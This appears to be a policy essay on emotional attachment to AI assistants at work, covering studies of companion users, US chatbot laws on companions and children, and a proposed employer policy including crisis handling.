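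*Large Language Lovers* (Lee, Bo and colleagues, 2026) examined how people in relationships with AI experienced the first change, using interviews with 13 people, a survey of 43 and 41,867 posts and comments from r/MyBoyfriendIsAI. None of the interviewees had set out to form a romantic relationship with an AI, and three said theirs grew out of productivity tasks such as job applications. Several had histories of trauma, and six said the AI met emotional needs that the people around them did not.

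People missed GPT-4o's humour and spontaneity. Some felt that OpenAI had "silenced" their companions, and stricter safety responses made the loss worse. One respondent described feeling mocked for oversharing, and another said the changes had taken away their ability to manage alone. Yet the disruption rarely ended the relationships. Some people preferred the new model, including one who wrote that their companion was "no longer mindlessly sycophantic".

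The tone of posts on the forum had been improving slowly before GPT-5 was released, dropped slightly at the release, and then declined slowly. Lee and colleagues had no similar forum to compare it with, and other events could have contributed to the decline, such as the Raine family's lawsuit later that month. They collected their material between October and December 2025, so it does not cover the final removal of GPT-4o. Their participants were also far more attached than most office workers will be. Still, the study is fairly good evidence that abrupt changes distress attached users, and it gives little reason to think such changes end the attachment.

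An employer can avoid much of this harm by choosing a restrained tone before staff get used to a warmer one, and by announcing later changes in advance. A restrained tone does not have to be cold. Adam's Law, a 2026 California law on chatbots and children named after Adam Raine, distinguishes ordinary kindness from behaviour that builds a relationship. Its text, which GovBuddy's *SB 1119* (2026) reproduces, requires companies to take reasonable measures to stop a chatbot from doing the following with a child:

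- claiming to be human, conscious or capable of emotion
- claiming to understand the child because of a special relationship
- simulating romantic interest
- encouraging the child to rely on it for emotional support
- discouraging breaks or suggesting that the child needs to come back often
- giving praise out of proportion to the context.

Most of this list would suit an AI office assistant for adults, which could follow it and still acknowledge that a user has had a bad week.

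### Restricting topics

A deployer can tell an assistant to decline personal subjects through a system prompt, a set of standing instructions that the model reads before each conversation. This is quick and inexpensive, but personal subjects are difficult to separate from work, which includes sick notes, appraisals, redundancies and condolences. An assistant that refuses to discuss illness cannot help a manager write to an employee who has cancer.

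A refusal may also come just after someone has admitted something painful. Participants in Lee and colleagues' study described such refusals as the loss of a safe space, and some reworded their messages to avoid being refused. Staff might also reword their messages, or switch to a personal account, where the employer's safeguards do not apply.

Restricting what the assistant does would probably be better than restricting what staff may mention. The instructions could rule out diagnosing people, playing a romantic partner and judging a colleague after hearing only one side. A worker could then mention a divorce when asking for help with a leave request, and the assistant could write the request without giving marriage counselling.

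### Limits on memory and time

Memory can make a chatbot seem more like a friend. Shi and colleagues want regulators to limit how much a chatbot remembers between emotionally supportive conversations, because they think such memory speeds up attachment. In Lee and colleagues' survey, product improvements, including larger memory limits, tended to deepen people's relationships with their AI companions.

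Providers control how memory works, although deployers can often switch it off. Lawmakers have begun to set limits for children. Adam's Law requires companies to turn off memory between conversations by default, and limits children to one hour per session and two hours a day unless a parent changes the settings. A bill published by the New York State Senate would bar a chatbot from using personal matters that a minor disclosed more than twelve hours earlier or in any previous session.

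An assistant that forgets past conversations can be less helpful. An employee may have to explain a bereavement again every time it affects a deadline. The assistant also cannot detect that someone has confided in it every night for two weeks, which is when a suggestion to talk to someone else might be most useful. More context can also improve advice. In one of Anthropic's examples, a user asked whether their text messages were clingy. Opus 4.7 answered that the messages were not, but pointed out that the user had described anxious thoughts throughout the conversation.

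Time limits are cruder because, like Bing's turn limits, they interrupt long spreadsheet sessions as well as long personal conversations, and they could end a conversation while someone is describing a crisis. For an office assistant, forgetting personal details between conversations seems better than cutting conversations off. The assistant could still remember work preferences, such as a preferred format for reports.

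### Notices when a conversation turns emotional

Shi and colleagues propose two notices. One would warn people at sign-up that they may come to use the software for emotional support, and that using it may make them less inclined to turn to other people. The other would appear when the software detects that a conversation has moved from a task to emotional support. The notices are meant to make users aware of this drift so they can decide whether to continue.

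The second notice could plausibly help, but it is untested. The 28-day trial found that personal conversations changed whom people said they would confide in, but it did not test whether a warning would prevent this. The first notice would also need careful wording, since nobody has shown that these stated preferences change how people treat their friends.

A notice could easily go wrong. Someone who has just written that their mother is dying may take it as a rebuke. On a work assistant, employees will learn from the notice that software is assessing the emotional content of what they type, and many will wonder who else can see the result. If it appears too often, people will stop reading it. The provider would normally have to build the feature, but an employer could get some of the benefit by telling staff at the start what the assistant is for and who can read the conversations.

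Reminding users that the assistant is a machine probably does less to limit emotional use. Weizenbaum's secretary knew ELIZA was a program and still wanted to be alone with it.

### Referring people to colleagues and professionals

An assistant can suggest that an employee talk to a friend, a colleague, a counsellor or a doctor. Anthropic has Claude recommend human guidance on high-stakes questions. It found that 22 percent of people seeking personal guidance mentioned other sources of support, such as family, professionals or other websites. The share who have such support could be higher, since people have no particular reason to mention it to a chatbot.

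The most encouraging evidence for referral is indirect. In Shi and colleagues' experiments, people who talked to a stranger for five minutes became more willing to confide in a human next time. A referral that leads to a conversation might therefore do some lasting good, but many referrals will achieve nothing. Advice to speak to the manager will not help an employee whose manager is the problem, and a helpline number after every sad remark soon seems dismissive.

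Hadley and Wright, who surveyed workers about personal use of AI, want employers to do more than refer people in distress. Hadley suggested to Canadian HR Reporter that companies configure AI tools to send employees back to colleagues with some questions, when the tools could have answered directly. For example, an assistant could summarise a client's file and then name the colleague who knows the client best. Other recommendations from the two researchers concern how the company is run:

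- Set guidelines for when people should deal with each other directly, and keep coaching, mentoring and conflict resolution mainly human.
- Offer "digital wellness" programmes that teach staff to recognise when they rely too much on AI for emotional support.
- Add questions about connections with colleagues to regular staff surveys.
- Train managers to notice how decisions about AI affect their teams, for example when daily meetings become monthly ones.
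- Spend some of the time AI saves on shared meals, outings or volunteering.

Hadley and Wright report that highly lonely employees were 27 percent less satisfied with their jobs and had a 90 percent greater intention to quit than those who were not very lonely. This gives employers a reason to care about loneliness, but it does not show that these measures reduce it. Unhappiness at work could also make people lonely. Several of the proposals are low-risk because they are worthwhile even without AI. The drawbacks are mainly for employees who dislike compulsory outings or find it maddening when an assistant withholds an answer.

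The guideline on conflict should still let employees rehearse a difficult conversation with AI before having it themselves.

### Which chatbots the law covers

Most new American laws on chatbot relationships regulate companion products or protect children, and place few limits on workplace assistants for adults. The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 243* (2025), in force since January 2026, is broader than most. It defines a companion chatbot as an AI system that gives adaptive, humanlike replies and "is capable of meeting a user's social needs", including by sustaining a relationship over several interactions.

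This definition depends on what a chatbot can do, whatever its maker calls it. *Adam's Law* (Eichen and Leong, 2026) concludes that it probably covers some general-purpose chatbots. A company that offers a covered chatbot must tell users that the chatbot is not human if a reasonable person could be misled. It must have a published procedure for preventing the chatbot from producing material that encourages suicide or self-harm, and for referring people who express such thoughts to crisis services. From July 2027, it must also report each year how many such referrals it made, without personal information. People injured by a violation can sue for at least $1,000 per violation.

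SB 243 excludes a bot "used only for" purposes such as customer service, business operations, productivity and internal research. Whether an internal assistant is exempt could depend on whether "used only for" refers to the employer's purpose in supplying the tool or to what people do with it. An ordinary office assistant is exempt under the first reading, but one that staff confide in may not be under the second.

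Adam's Law is clearer than SB 243 about workplace chatbots. It uses the same definition of a companion chatbot but exempts an organisation that offers one only to its own personnel for use at work. This exemption applies only to the new law's rules for children and does not change SB 243.

New York's 2025 law is narrower. New York State Senate's *Section 1700* (2025) covers systems "designed to simulate" a sustained human relationship, but only if they remember earlier interactions, ask unprompted questions about emotions and keep up a dialogue about personal matters. It exempts systems that a business uses solely for internal purposes or employee productivity, and those designed and marketed mainly for efficiency. A covered chatbot must try to detect suicidal statements and refer the user to a crisis service, according to Public.Law's *N.Y. General Business Law Section 1701*.

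In October 2026 New York added a law for under-18s. Levy (2026) reports in *New York enacts ban on 'unsafe' chatbot behavior with kids* that it bans a dozen "unsafe" features of companion chatbots from 1 January 2027, and that a violation could lead to damages or the shutdown of the chatbot. Colorado's 2026 law requires any publicly available conversational AI service to estimate users' ages.

| Law | What it covers | Main requirements | An internal office assistant |
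|---|---|---|---|
| California, SB 243 | Chatbots able to meet social needs | Crisis procedure, notice that it is AI | Exempt if "used only for" business purposes |
| California, Adam's Law | The same chatbots, mainly when children use them | Age checks, memory and time limits, audits | Exempt if only for staff at work |
| New York, 2025 | Chatbots designed to simulate a relationship | Detection of suicidal statements, referral | Exempt if solely for internal use |
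| New York, 2026 | Companion chatbots used by under-18s | Ban on a dozen features | Adult staff not protected |
| Colorado, 2026 | Publicly available conversational AI | Age estimation | Not publicly available |

More rules are likely. The Future of Privacy Forum's *2026 Chatbot Legislation Tracker* (2026) counts nearly 126 chatbot bills in 37 states that year. The exemptions in these bills will matter as much as the duties they impose. *Google is helping write AI chatbot safety laws* (McQue, 2026) reports that technology companies are trying to shape state rules to exempt some of their own key products.

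### Should the law follow actual use?

Shi and colleagues argue that the law should apply to chatbots based on how people use them, because emotional support often arises during ordinary tasks on products not sold as companions. The Virginia Division of Legislative Services' *2026 AI Chatbots Report* (2026), written for lawmakers, similarly finds no meaningful policy difference between AI companions and chatbots that people happen to use for companionship, since the risks come from the same technology and design.

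Shi and colleagues' second argument is that most safety rules address a harmful message or session, but a person could have a hundred harmless conversations and still gradually stop confiding in friends. Besides the notices and memory limits, they would have chatbots periodically encourage people to share their concerns with someone they know. They would also forbid companies to reward emotional conversations that make people spend more time or return more often, and would require large companies to publish independent audits of whether heavy emotional use is associated with less human contact.

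The argument about scope is sound, but California has already gone further than Shi and colleagues suggest when they describe SB 243 as focused on companion platforms. The argument about time is harder to turn into law, and there are three serious objections to it.

Compliance would be expensive. When Adam's Law was still a bill, business groups led by the California Chamber of Commerce called its requirements too prescriptive and burdensome, and a group representing start-ups said start-ups would bear disproportionate costs. Those requirements mostly concerned children, and requiring companies to track emotional use among all users would cost more. Limiting the audits to major companies, as Shi and colleagues propose, would partly answer this objection.

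The rules could also be vague. The law firm Crowell & Moring's *California’s Chatbot Bill May Impose Substantial Compliance Burdens on Many Companies* warns that SB 243's definition may cover website chatbots and virtual assistants with innocuous purposes. "Actual use" is vaguer still, because a product's legal status could change with its customers' habits. For example, a drafting tool might legally become a companion chatbot because a few hundred lonely people used it for company.

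Intrusion seems the strongest objection, because a law meant to protect people who confide in a chatbot would require the company to monitor them more closely. Software must analyse every conversation to detect which ones have turned emotional. To find out whether someone is withdrawing from friends, the company would have to follow that person for months and learn about their life outside the chatbot.

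Rules about the chatbot's behaviour avoid most of these problems. Regulators can use invented conversations to test whether a chatbot claims a special bond with someone or discourages them from seeing friends, without reading anyone's real conversations. Such rules could apply to every general-purpose chatbot, which would answer the argument about scope. They would not cover gradual changes in people's relationships, which researchers would study with volunteers, at least until there is better evidence that those changes occur.

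### Refusal or limited support

The simplest rule for an employer would be to have its assistant decline all emotional conversations and give the number of a counselling service. This rule is easy to explain, and it prevents the assistant from giving bad advice about a marriage. An employee who has a friend to phone would lose little.

Anthropic found people telling Claude that they were using AI because they could not reach or afford a professional. They may have nobody else to talk to. Employees may have access to free counselling through work, but some distrust it, and an appointment in two weeks does little for someone who needs to talk at eleven at night.

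Limited support is a middle course in which the assistant acknowledges what the person has said, helps with a practical next step, is honest about what it does not know and encourages contact with other people. It does not offer treatment, promise to be there for the person or try to prolong the conversation. The main risk is that this helps enough for someone to keep postponing proper help. If the assistant refuses instead, a person who has finally described a problem may conclude that there is no point in telling anyone.

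The second risk seems worse in a crisis, and the first over months. That favours giving support when someone first asks for it, and urging them more strongly to seek human help if the same trouble keeps coming back. An employer could test this by trying two versions of its assistant with volunteers and asking them in confidence a month later whether they had talked to anyone else.

### A policy for one assistant

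Suppose an American company with 400 staff supplies an assistant inside its email program and on work phones. Its policy could fit on one page:

1. The assistant is for work. Staff will not get into trouble for mentioning personal matters to it.
2. It will offer brief support, but will not diagnose anyone, act as a friend or partner, or judge people it has not heard from.
3. It does not carry personal details from one conversation to the next.
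4. Managers cannot read conversations. The policy names the few people who can, such as a security investigator, and the circumstances in which they may do so.
5. The company will give two weeks' notice before changing the model or its tone, unless there is an urgent safety problem.

The fourth rule should promise only what the company will do. Staff have good reason to doubt a more generous promise, because Pillsbury broke its promise about email.

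When the worker in the earlier example asks for help with an angry email, the assistant writes a calmer version that keeps the complaint about a missed deadline and leaves out the insults. It adds one sentence, such as "That sounds like a tiring few weeks, though I've only heard your side of it." It asks only for facts the email needs, such as the new deadline, and offers to help plan a conversation with the colleague. If the worker then describes the quarrel, the assistant can respond kindly, but it does not agree that the colleague is malicious or ask how long the worker has felt this way.

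If the worker comes back night after night, the assistant needs another way to recognise the pattern, since it doesn't keep personal details. The company could have it store only the dates of conversations it classed as personal, delete them after two weeks and show them to nobody but the worker. After five such evenings in two weeks, the assistant might write: "You've brought this up on several evenings. I can help you think it through, but I can't replace someone who knows you. Is there anyone you could tell this week?"

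If the worker names a friend, the assistant can help write the first message. If the worker has nobody to contact, it can explain how to book confidential counselling or how to find a doctor or a community group outside the company. It then answers the worker's question as usual and does not repeat the suggestion for two weeks.

Mistakes would do little harm because only the employee would see the message. If the software wrongly classed 2 percent of ordinary conversations as personal, and its errors were independent, someone who had one such conversation on each of ten evenings would have less than a one-in-a-million chance of receiving the message by mistake. A human resources officer who writes about other people's illnesses would receive it more often and should be able to turn it off.

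A statement of suicidal intent overrides the other rules. The assistant stops the task, says it takes the statement seriously, and asks whether the person is in immediate danger. It shows a button that connects to 988, the American crisis line, and advises calling the emergency services if the danger is immediate. It encourages the person to contact someone who can be with them now. It says that it is a machine and cannot call for help itself, so that the person does not wait for it to do so. It gives no information about methods and does not end the conversation because of a time limit or topic rule.

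The hardest decision in the policy is whether the assistant should also alert someone at the company. An alert might save a person who would not press the button. But managers are rarely trained to respond, some alerts would be false, and staff who knew about them might stop telling the assistant anything. Adam's Law gives companies a similar choice when a child is in imminent danger. They can either notify a linked parent or give the child a direct way to reach a crisis line. For adults at work, the direct connection seems the better default. A company that wants alerts should send them to a trained outside crisis service and tell staff so before they first use the assistant.

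Before launch, the company should test the assistant many times on invented versions of all three situations, with different wording, and have a clinician review its replies in the situations involving suicide. It should repeat the tests whenever the provider updates the model, because an update can change the assistant's replies even if the company's instructions stay the same.
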